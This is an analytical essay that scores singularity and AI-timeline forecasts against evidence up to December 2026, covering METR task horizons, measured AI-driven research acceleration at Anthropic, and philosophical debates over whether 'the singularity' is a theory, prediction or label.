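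- In November, the group forecast that AI would probably be able to replace the best human researchers during 2027.

These forecasts are for different milestones, so their dates are not strictly comparable. Forecasters should revise their estimates when they get new evidence, and this group published its revisions in both directions. But if an estimate can move by several years and back again within twelve months, the exact month given is not very informative.

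### The symptoms Vinge looked for

Besides dates, Vinge suggested signs that the Singularity was on its way or would not happen. A sign is useful only if it is more likely in one case than in the other. Suppose you think the two cases are equally likely, and a certain sign has an 80% chance of appearing if a Singularity is coming and a 60% chance if it is not. Seeing the sign should raise your estimate that a Singularity is coming only from 50% to 57%.

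Hardware did level off in one respect in the early 2000s, which Vinge had described as a bad sign, but not for the reason he gave. The clock speed of ordinary processors rose from about 60 megahertz in 1993 to more than 3,000 around 2004, then nearly stopped rising because faster chips became too hot. Manufacturers turned to chips that do many calculations at once, which happened to suit AI well.

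On the evidence of 2026, computing as a whole has not levelled off, which would have been a sign against the Singularity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or more than triples each year. Much of this growth comes from buying more chips rather than better ones, so it would slow if investors lost interest.

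Vinge wrote elsewhere that another bad sign would be software becoming too complex for engineers to manage. That sign is also mostly absent. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write over 80% of the approved code at Anthropic, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. But they also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days. Engineers can also build very complex neural networks with little idea of how they work inside, which is not quite the success Vinge had in mind.

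Vinge counted more biological styles of computing as a good sign, and wrote in 1993 that work on neural networks would benefit from "a closer connection with biological life". Neural networks have since come to dominate AI, and they learn from examples, as animals do. But they run on ordinary digital chips, and the usual method of training them is not known to resemble anything in the brain. The sign is present in a loose sense, but it is weak evidence because it would also be present if neural networks became very useful and then stopped improving.

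So far, there is little sign across the economy of the technological unemployment he expected, and most executives in the survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues saw no effect on jobs at their firms. Serious losses in a few occupations can be missed in an overall figure like that, and nobody can yet know whether any such losses will last.

One of his smaller predictions has done better. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. That worry is now common among artists because of image generators, which did not require anything close to superhuman intelligence.

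Vinge also thought the event that set off the Singularity would probably surprise even the researchers involved, who might think they were "just tweaking some parameters". AI companies now announce target dates for automating their own research. If one of them meets its target and an intelligence explosion follows, Vinge will have been right about the explosion, but it won't have surprised the researchers as he expected.

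### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

The most widely cited trend in current forecasts comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems soon get nearly full marks on any one test, so no single test can track them for long. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, from single steps that take a software developer a few seconds to research problems that experts work on for eight hours. It measured each task's difficulty by how long a human expert spends on it. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

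Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The upper end of that estimate was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only 27 minutes. The Decoder criticizes the test for having only 14 samples.

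In April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that the horizon was doubling every four months, and his colleague Eli Lifland estimated every four and a half. Both had previously used five and a half. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in August 2027 if it doubled every four months, or around March 2028 if it doubled every five and a half. If the required success rate were 80% instead, a doubling time of four months would put the date at about September 2028.

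Forecasters also have to decide how long a horizon would be enough to replace programmers. In the same April update, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one year, because a newer model had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, this change in how he interpreted the measure brings the date forward by about six months on its own. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called the reliance on this judgement a huge weakness of the method and were not sure that any finite horizon would correspond to full automation.

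They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers, partly for this reason. METR's tasks have also become too short to measure the best systems, and METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This set of tasks therefore can't show whether the trend continues or stops.

Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that the trend was of little use for predicting when AI could replace most workers, and that it was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The first point still seems right, since a system that scores well on a test is not always useful at work. The second is now much less convincing because the horizon has grown faster since then.

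### Has AI doubled the pace at Anthropic?

From August to October 2026, METR researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

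Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index showed a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company would cross if AI caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. A speed-up of 1.9 times adds 0.9 to the original pace. AI accounts for 80% of that increase, or 0.72, so AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the original. These central figures put Anthropic close to the threshold but below it, though the uncertainty is large enough that it could be on either side.

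Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes a comment from Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought from her reading of the report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In the statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy.

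The estimate has other weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But the speed-up could increase as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no evidence of obstacles that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about them several times and had no confidence in this conclusion.

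Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and McCandlish defended the removal by saying the details would help other companies go faster. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only with scores from models that Anthropic has not released.

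The report is still much better evidence than the staff's own impressions. In informal polls, employees with access to the newest internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. An earlier review by METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research.

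### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The METR report led the AI Futures Project to compare reality with its scenario again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that an AI-driven pace of 1.7 times was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario its own authors had considered fast. The comparison covers only one quantity at one company. If the total speed-up were 1.3 times, the lower end of METR's range, AI would account for a pace of only about 1.2 times, and the scenario would look much less accurate.

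The result also counts against the group's later model. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of an AI-driven pace of at least 1.7 times in November 2026 at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues admitted that the result was very unexpected and could not firmly conclude what had gone wrong.

They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. Their methods give different dates:

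- February 2027, if they keep only those runs of their model that match the 1.7 figure.
- July or September 2027, from a simpler extrapolation of how good AI is at choosing research ideas.
- Late 2027, from the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated.
- Mid-2028, from how much staff say that AI speeds up their work.

Several of these four results use data from the same company, so they are not independent. The milestone is also hard to check, because no company is likely to face that choice. Observers would have to look for indirect evidence, such as a company whose progress did not slow when it moved its researchers to other work.

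The forecast applies only if companies do not deliberately slow down by much. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to posts reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If governments or companies impose longer delays and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, the forecast will not have failed.

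OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman called this an internal goal when he announced it in October 2025 and said the company might fail completely, as HotNews.ro reports. Missing the target would not show that anyone's forecast was wrong, because a company can sincerely aim for something it thinks has a 30% chance of happening. OpenAI would also judge its own success, unless outsiders agreed on a test beforehand.

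Chan and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, are more cautious. They write that some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI will automate research projects lasting months. The best systems now complete research tasks that take people hours to days, but in 2023 they could complete only tasks that take seconds. They also describe an early automated system that produced a paper good enough to pass peer review at a workshop.

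The paper gives reasons why the trend might not continue. For example, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. AI systems can make up for this in programming and mathematics by generating attempts and checking which ones work, but that is slower and more expensive in biology.

Klainerman doubts the forecasts for a different reason. He compares self-improving AI to the attempt to create life from simple chemicals. In seventy years, chemists have made many of the components but have not got them to sustain one another. He thinks improving parts of an AI system under human direction is likewise very different from building one that keeps improving by itself. The comparison is a useful warning against assuming that partial successes will add up to the whole. But AI companies do use AI systems to build the next ones, whereas chemists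 have no partly living cell that already does much of their work.

Klainerman expects people to remain responsible for major improvements that need new ideas "for the foreseeable future". His forecast has no date, so it is harder to score than the ones he criticises. He also attacks a prediction by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman that AI will be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. Tsimerman's "few years" is vague, but his prediction can eventually be checked.

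### The record in December 2026

The table leaves out claims that have neither a date nor a measure.

| Claim | Date | What would refute it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population becomes infinite (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot) | 13 November 2026 | A finite population on that date | Refuted, if read as unconditional |
| Ultraintelligent machine more probable than not (Good) | End of 2000 | No single outcome, but absence counts against it | No such machine appeared |
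| Greater-than-human intelligence (Vinge) | 2023 | No such intelligence by then | Missed on any ordinary reading |
| The same event, not before 2005 or after 2030 (Vinge) | 2005 to 2030 | Arrival outside those years | Right about 2005, open for 2030 |
| Computer passes a long Turing test (Kurzweil) | End of 2029 | No computer passes under the rules of the bet | Open |
| Intelligence expanded a millionfold (Kurzweil) | 2045 | Hardly anyone has merged with machines | Open, with no agreed measure |
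| METR's task horizon doubles about every four months | Continuing | Clearly slower growth on tasks that are long enough | Held into early 2026, now hard to measure |
| AI doubles the pace of progress at Anthropic | No fixed date | A pace due to AI that stays well below double | Disputed, with a central estimate near 1.7 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Companies still need their best researchers at the end of 2027 and have not slowed down | Open |
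| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI's target) | March 2028 | No such system by then, though this is a target | Open |
| AI automates months-long research projects (Chan and colleagues, tentatively) | Mid-2028 | People still have to do much of the work on such projects | Open |

The older forecasts did badly, and most of the recent ones cannot be judged yet. The best recent evidence supports fast progress in AI, but it comes largely from tasks whose answers are easy to check and from a company that withheld much of the data. A slowdown in 2027 would count against several forecasts at once because they depend on the same trends.

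### Fast progress would not show that the future is unpredictable

If every open forecast in the table came true, AI systems would take over research in 2027 and Kurzweil would win his bet. That would show that AI had progressed very fast and that some people had seen it coming. But none of these forecasts is about wages, elections or how people spend their days, so their success would not show whether anyone could forecast society afterwards.

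Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would probably arrive by 2030, and he also claimed that life after it would be unknowable. If it arrives by then, his forecast of the technology will have been right, and it will become possible to test the second claim, but the arrival alone won't confirm it.

Forecasters could now prepare a test of the claim that life after the singularity is unpredictable. They might choose an observable milestone, such as an AI system completing a set of month-long research projects without help. Before it happened, they would record probabilities for the share of American adults in paid work, the price of electricity and the party in government in several countries, each three years after the milestone. They would later compare these forecasts with a simple baseline, such as assuming no change. Beating the baseline by about as much as they do today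 would count against the claim, while failing to beat it when they used to would support the claim.

A few forecasts of this kind exist. In one ending of *AI 2027*, people control superintelligence, power falls to a small group of technology owners and government officials, and humanity starts colonising space around 2030. Chan and colleagues think faster research might favour attackers in biology, because viruses spread by themselves but people have to manufacture and distribute vaccines. Such forecasts can be tested only if superintelligence or very fast progress arrives first.

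The AI Futures Project's specialists had a detailed model, but they failed to foresee the speed-up at Anthropic and were badly wrong about the pace of AI less than three months ahead. This is a small piece of evidence on the other side. If forecasters made similar mistakes about prices and employment, their prediction horizon would be very short. But outsiders could hardly observe the quantity that the project got wrong, and METR reduced the uncertainty by looking at the company's data.

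## Is the singularity a theory, a prediction or a label?

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to find out what Vinge was claiming about the singularity by getting people to criticise the concept. He invited 34 people to comment, including I. J. Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Anyone could then join a two-week debate on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technology, but Hanson gave up ten days into it.

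On 16 September, Hanson wrote that he had wrongly assumed Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold people's attention. He concluded that Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast the changes would come, but Hanson thought these were not part of the concept and that Vinge was unwilling to defend them.

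About half an hour earlier, Hanson had forwarded a message in which Vinge reduced his position to two mild claims and said they left the world afterwards "not at all specified or restricted". For planning, Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", a "soft takeoff" and no singularity. He counted a singularity that nobody could recognise as "no singularity", so people who noticed nothing unusual could not tell whether one had happened. He also recalled a 1982 AI conference where an audience member said one version, in which people and their machines form a single larger organism, had happened centuries ago. If the concept can describe the 1600s as well as the 2030s, it rules out few possibilities.

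Hanson's verdict was a little harsh, though. In the same message Vinge ranked his scenarios, and others can dispute that ranking. He put a very hard takeoff first and, second, a future with no singularity because people never learn to manage complex software. His claim that "big changes will come when we get superhumans" is also a conditional prediction rather than a label. It would be false if superhuman minds arrived and life went on much as before for fifty years. The prediction is weak, because Vinge never specified how big the changes had to be.

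Five days before Hanson's verdict, Yudkowsky had written that debate required a specific model with "challengeable assumptions", and that Vinge's idea was "too abstract to be analyzed for correctness or flaws". He also called the idea correct, which is odd, because nobody can know that a claim is correct if nobody can analyse it for correctness. But his demand for a specific model was reasonable, and the later growth models of self-improving AI meet it, since critics can challenge the value of each parameter.

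Hanson replied that he had wanted Vinge to supply the model. He found Yudkowsky's analysis opaque and thought its assumptions too unusual to represent what Vinge probably meant. He had asked about Vinge's concept in particular to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". A growth model's success supports that model, but it does not turn everything else people mean by "the singularity" into a theory.

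### The case for calling it a hypothesis

Some researchers have tried to turn the idea into a claim that evidence could refute. For a conference in Munich, Eden (2010) asked what the singularity hypothesis claims, whether anyone could refute or corroborate it, and what, if anything, is accelerating.

Eden, Moor and colleagues wanted contributors to their 2012 essay collection, *Singularity Hypotheses*, to restate the idea as a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture", and they printed short rebuttals by critics after the essays. In the opening chapter, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) describe the singularity as an event or phase that will radically change civilisation, and perhaps human nature, before the middle of this century. This description can be proved wrong because it has a date, but "radically" is vague. Someone born in 1900 had seen the arrival of antibiotics, airliners and nuclear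 weapons by 1950, and could fairly have called those changes radical.

The chapter also contains an argument from acceleration:

1. The history of technology shows that progress has long been accelerating.
2. There are good reasons to think that the acceleration will continue for at least several more decades.
3. If it does, technology will radically transform our bodies, minds, societies and economies.
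4. So this transformation is likely.

Evidence can count for or against each premise, which is an advantage over Vinge's two claims. The first premise needs to specify a measure, because some measures, such as the speed of airliners, have not risen since the 1960s. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and the main reason for believing it is that some trends have already lasted a long time.

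The conclusion includes neither superintelligence nor unpredictability. Anyone who accepts the argument believes that people can foresee the transformation decades in advance. The argument is testable partly because it leaves out the claim of unpredictability, which Vinge chose the word "singularity" to express.

Thorstad also treats the singularity as a hypothesis, but he argues against it. His version ends in a break in history after which people's fate depends largely on how they interact with artificial agents. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, but the gains in chess, weather prediction and protein folding have been only linear.

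This is good evidence that better hardware alone doesn't bring proportionate gains in ability. It is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because large gains can also come from better methods. In 2020, for example, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures far more accurately than any earlier program. There is also no unit of intelligence by which one computer could be 33 million times as intelligent as another. Still, data can make Thorstad's version more or less likely, as one would expect of a hypothesis but not of a label.

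### Literal, metaphorical or nonsensical

In 2023 a critic argued in *Philosophy & Technology* that no meaning of "singularity" could make "singularitarianism" defensible. This is the view that a technological singularity will probably happen soon and that people should act to make it beneficial, or at least harmless. The critic said that the concept of a singularity must be literal, metaphorical or nonsensical, and that each possibility is a problem for that view.

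Taken literally, the word refers to a mathematical singularity. The critic thinks that these appear in equations but probably never in nature, and gives the example of water circling a plughole. A simple formula for the water's speed is

s = c/r,

where r is the distance from the centre and c is a constant. At the centre r is 0, so the formula gives no finite speed, but no real water moves infinitely fast.

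Chalmers and others do not expect a literal infinity, only something close enough to it to be important. The critic replies that they cannot drop the infinity and keep the rest of the claim, but the plughole example suggests that they can. If the water moves at 10 centimetres a second 10 centimetres from the centre, the formula gives 100 centimetres a second at one centimetre. The infinite speed at the centre is false, but the tenfold increase may be roughly right, and anyone could check it by filming the water.

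Taken metaphorically, the singularity is a technological change that radically alters civilisation. Here the critic argues that believers rely on exponential trends although the same data fit an S-shaped, or logistic, curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. Suppose some ability starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. One curve is exponential, and the other is logistic with a ceiling of 1,000:

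| Year | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

Nobody with imperfect measurements could tell these curves apart in year 5, which is a strong objection to confidently extending an exponential trend. The critic also claims that a natural law of logistic growth makes singularitarianism probably false, but that depends on where the ceiling is. If human ability in this example is 100, the exponential curve passes it after about 6.6 years and the logistic curve after about 6.8. The ceiling hardly changes when machines overtake people, though it greatly changes what happens later.

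The supposed law that everything levels off has the same weakness that critics find in Kurzweil's law. Many things do level off, but the law doesn't specify when or at what level, so after any failed forecast of a slowdown, people can say it is still to come.

The critic also points out that Kurzweil describes growth as exponential, although his chart of milestones in evolution and technology fits a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run history, works from similar curves but interprets dates like this as the time when growth starts to slow, whereas Kurzweil expects it to take off. The objection shows that the hypothesis is unproven, but it is still a hypothesis because later data can settle the matter.

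The critic also uses the "slowdown hypothesis". Researchers can measure progress only on the parts of intelligence they know about. If general intelligence requires thirty parts and researchers know ten, machines could do well on all ten, and each of the other twenty would still need its own research. This seemed more likely in 2012, when most AI programs did one thing. Since then, single systems have learned to translate, write code and solve mathematical problems through largely the same training. This training may be unable to produce some of the missing abilities, but researchers don't always have to work on each ability separately.

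The remaining possibility is that the concept is nonsense. The claim that a singularity is coming would then be meaningless, and the critic concludes that it would also be unfalsifiable and pseudoscientific. But these are different faults, and Popper used falsifiability to test whether a claim is scientific, not whether it is meaningful. "Machines will surpass people one day" is clear enough, even though no observation could refute it.

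A word can also have several meanings without being meaningless. The critic anticipates this reply and objects to Hanson, who in 2008 used "singularity" for any overwhelming departure from earlier trends, including the Big Bang, farming and industry. The critic compares him to Humpty Dumpty in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who makes words mean whatever he chooses. Hanson had himself complained ten years earlier that the word was used this loosely. But he defined what he meant by it, so readers can check whether farming qualifies. The critic's better objection is that a plain phrase such as "a departure from earlier trends" could replace the word.

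The critic advises dropping the concept. That would be a smaller loss than it sounds, because the critic accepts that, without it, people could still build machines with superhuman intelligence and plan for the effects of advanced AI.

### The charge of faith

Other critics ask what belief in the singularity is based on. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, consider claims about momentous, unseen things, such as the claim that the singularity will happen within a century. They distinguish three views about when someone should believe such a claim. Rationalists require a proof or, in a milder version, a clearly good argument. Empiricists require direct perception of the thing. Fideists believe without evidence, or even against it.

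Bringsjord and Bringsjord reject the arguments for the singularity, and nobody has perceived one, so they conclude that belief in it is faith. They think this may be acceptable in religion but not in science. They later added that people might be able to compute things that no ordinary computer can, in which case AI on ordinary computers could never match them. They argued that this possibility makes Chalmers's premise that there will be human-level AI uncertain. Michael Anissimov, a defender of the idea, replied that there is no good reason to think that brains have such powers. Even if the possibility makes Chalmers's premise uncertain, a person can still have good evidence for it.

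The main problem is that their three options leave out ordinary inference from incomplete evidence. A seismologist may expect a large earthquake in California within a century. The earthquake would be momentous, nobody has perceived it, and she can't prove it will happen. Yet her belief isn't faith, because she has records of past earthquakes and measurements of the strain in the rock. People who expect a singularity have much weaker evidence, but it can be of the same kind.

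One of their own observations shows this. In 2011 they argued against the singularity by noting that a sharp toddler made "a mockery" of any machine that tried to use natural language. That is no longer true. If it was evidence against the singularity, the machines' later success with language must be at least some evidence for it.

Vinge replied that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics. For questions about future technology, he thought people should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He didn't mind if some of those involved had faith, since entrepreneurs without it would fail less often but also innovate less. Faith can be useful in this way without being accurate. An investor can back a project with a 10% chance of success without believing it will succeed.

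The charge does fit some believers. In a 1998 comment for Hanson, the science-fiction writer David Brin warned that clever people have long put their faith in "transcendental dreams". He then said he believed a singularity was highly likely because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept", which is a reason to hope for one rather than to expect one.

Geraci and Robinson describe Geraci's earlier argument that Moravec and Kurzweil borrowed the structure of their claims from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts, such as the Book of Revelation. The resemblance is a good reason to look for wishful thinking, but it can't show that the claims are false.

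### Popper on prophecy

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought that the ability to predict eclipses had encouraged an old hope of predicting history. People hoped that social scientists could find the laws of society, as astronomers had found the laws of the heavens, and use them to predict the next revolution.

Popper's warning against treating a trend as a law applies most clearly to Kurzweil. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil claims that his "law of accelerating returns" proves the singularity is inevitable. A record of past improvement can make a forecast reasonable without making the outcome inevitable.

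By Popper's account, the historicists he attacked also thought that politics should lessen what Marx called the "birth pangs" of the next stage of society. Singularitarians similarly say that the singularity is coming and that people should make sure it goes well. The comparison doesn't apply to people who want to delay or ban advanced AI, since they don't think its arrival is inevitable.

Perone quotes Popper's remark that prophets run little risk of being exposed, because they can always retreat to less sweeping predictions. Vinge retreated in this way in 1998, when he restated his prediction in milder terms, but he did so openly and in answer to criticism, which is how Popper wanted people to treat their ideas.

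The best reply to Popper is to make the prediction conditional. Chalmers did this by adding "absent defeaters" to each step of his argument, but his list of possible defeaters is open-ended. If AI reached human level and no superintelligence followed for a century, a defender could find whatever had stopped it and call that the defeater. The prediction would then be hardly more than the truism that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. The claim becomes testable if its defenders list the defeaters beforehand, such as a world war, a ban or a collapse in the supply of chips. It would then fail if none of these occurred and superintelligence still did not arrive within the predicted time.

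Popper allowed conditional predictions about society, so *Can we predict the future course of history?* suggests that his argument also leaves room for cliodynamics, the quantitative study of historical change associated with Peter Turchin, which does not aim at unconditional forecasts. AI researchers could also make conditional predictions, for example that progress at a company will at least triple if AI systems do 90% of its research and its computing power keeps growing as before.

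Trends can still support predictions, and Popper went too far in denying this. In Tetlock's study of political forecasts, simple rules that extended recent trends were more accurate than the average expert. Extending a trend is often the best method available, as long as forecasters don't mistake the trend for a law.

### A prediction about forecasters

The unpredictability claim is easier to test if one treats it as a prediction about forecasters. In its strong version, it implies that no forecast of society after superintelligence will do better than a simple baseline, except by luck. Forecasts recorded before superintelligence and scored afterwards could test this fairly, given four safeguards:

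1. Independent judges choose the milestone and write the questions. They leave out anything that physics or the calendar already settles.
2. Several teams with different methods take part. The judges keep the forecasts secret, so that neither governments nor AI systems can act on them.
3. The same teams answer similar questions about an earlier period of the same length, before the milestone. This shows how good they are in normal conditions.
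4. The judges choose the baseline at the start.

Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions and the baseline gives each answer a 50% chance. The baseline's squared-error score is 0.25, and lower scores are better. A team that gives its preferred answer a 70% chance every time scores 0.21 if it is right on 70 questions, which beats the baseline, but 0.29 if it is right on only 50, which is worse than the baseline.

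The judges would need many questions, because it is easier to score well on a few by luck. Someone who guesses at random has about a 17% chance of getting at least seven out of ten right, but only about one chance in 25,000 of getting at least 70 out of 100. These figures assume that the questions are independent, and questions about one society seldom are. An economic crash could change employment, house prices and the result of the next election. The questions would therefore need to cover many countries and subjects.

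A clear success by one team would refute the claim that nobody can forecast society after superintelligence, even if every other team failed. It would not refute the milder claim that forecasting becomes harder, which the judges would test by comparing each team's advantage over the baseline before and after the milestone.

Failure would be much less informative, since the teams may just have been bad at forecasting. Suppose you think the strong claim is as likely to be true as false. The teams will fail if it is true, but you think they have a 60% chance of failing even if it is false, because forecasting is hard. Their failure should then raise your confidence in the claim only from 50% to about 63%. If they had done well on the earlier period, you might put their chance of failing if the claim is false at 20%, and the same failure would raise your confidence to 83%. Even then, failure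 would not prove the claim, which is about every possible forecaster, because someone outside the test might have succeeded with a better method.

The judges would also need a rule for questions that no longer make sense. If money disappeared, a question about wages would have no answer. Throwing out such questions would inflate the teams' scores, because it would remove the changes that surprised them most. It would be better to let teams assign a probability to "this question has no answer", so that a team that expected money to disappear would get credit for it. No rule would help if superintelligence killed everyone, as several forecasters predict, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

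### Does "nothing can be known" contradict itself?

Taken strictly, the statement that nothing can be known about the world after the singularity is about people's knowledge now. It doesn't contradict itself, although anyone who makes it seems to be claiming to know something about that world. Similarly, if I say that I have no idea what is in a locked box, I am describing my own knowledge and not the contents.

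Anyone who says the world after the singularity is unknowable and then describes it is making contradictory claims. To say that superhuman minds will run that world, and that it will be stranger than anything in history, is to claim to know at least two things about it. Vinge often called the future unknowable and described it anyway. In his 1998 message he said that he liked to speculate about the world afterwards, usually after admitting that he "shouldn't have any business doing so". Hanson took such speculation as a sign that Vinge did not really believe the future was unknowable.

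A careful speaker could avoid the problem by saying that nobody can know anything beyond what the definition of the singularity implies. This claim is consistent but needs support, and good support for a limit on knowledge usually comes from knowing a lot about the subject. Suppose a weather model starts with an error of 1% of the normal variation in the weather, and the error doubles every two days. After about 13 days, the error is as large as the variation, and the forecast is useless. Meteorologists can calculate such a limit because they understand how the atmosphere behaves.

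Nobody has a similar model of how a small mistake about a superintelligence's goals would grow into a large mistake about wages or elections. Anyone who had one would already know a lot about the world after superintelligence. It is therefore hard to find evidence for total ignorance of that world. Partial ignorance is much easier to defend, and forecasters could measure it.

### What a label can do

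A label can be useful before there is a theory. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909 and deliberately left open what genes were. Biologists used it productively for more than forty years before anyone worked out the structure of DNA. Someone might defend "the singularity" in the same way, as a temporary name for whatever follows superintelligence.

But when biologists began using the word "gene", they already had observations to explain. When Gregor Mendel crossed purple-flowered and white-flowered peas, about three-quarters of the second generation had purple flowers, and other people could repeat the experiment. No one has made a comparable observation that "the singularity" would help explain. The term refers to a future event, and people who use it disagree about which event.

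The word may still help people think. One of Hanson's commentators thought it could jolt people out of assuming that progress follows a straight line. He also worried that its mathematical associations encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect a vertical leap. He suggested renaming it "the transcendence" or "the transcension", though these names sound about as religious.

Sandberg made a more serious complaint, that the concept ends discussion. Hanson agreed and called "unknowable" a "mental block" for many intelligent people interested in the future. He wrote that many of Vinge's fans even rebuked others for attempting analysis, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans.

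Neither Sandberg nor Hanson measured how often this happened, and there is evidence against their view. Hanson's own debate, Eden's conferences and Chalmers's analysis were all about the singularity. Someone who uses the word for an intelligence explosion can still ask how fast it would be. Discussion ends when people claim that nothing can be known, and they could make that claim without using the word.

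The word's association with films has also harmed the debate. Eden found that films such as *The Terminator* had linked it so closely to murderous robots that critics often attacked film plots instead of published arguments. Some attributed the plots to researchers who had rejected them. Eden calls such plots "pulp" singularities and denies that they are scientific hypotheses. He is right that refuting a film does not refute Chalmers's argument, but a writer who avoids the word has less need to explain the difference.

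### Narrower terms

Many researchers now prefer other terms. Bostrom largely avoided "singularity" in his 2014 book. In 2013 the Singularity Institute, an AI-risk research group co-founded by Yudkowsky, changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The change is only weak evidence that the term had lost favour, because the institute had sold its old name to another organisation.

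"Superintelligence" refers to a level of ability, and a "takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI defined by its effect, a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. An AI that was no better than an average office worker but cost a hundredth as much might be transformative without being superintelligent.

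In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined one such term, "slow takeoff", precisely. In a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% growth a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one requires 100%. Economists could check which doubling came first. If neither happened, a forecast of a slow takeoff would remain untested. A great change that economic statistics missed would not meet the definition.

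The other terms are less exact. People can argue about how far a machine must surpass the best humans to be superintelligent. Comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution is also hard because historians disagree about when that revolution began, and British workers' wages rose very little during its first decades. Observers in 2040 could therefore agree on every economic statistic and still disagree about whether AI had been transformative.

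None of these terms includes unpredictability. Researchers can study how quickly a takeoff might happen without first deciding whether anyone could forecast life afterwards. Those who think nobody could must argue for that separately.
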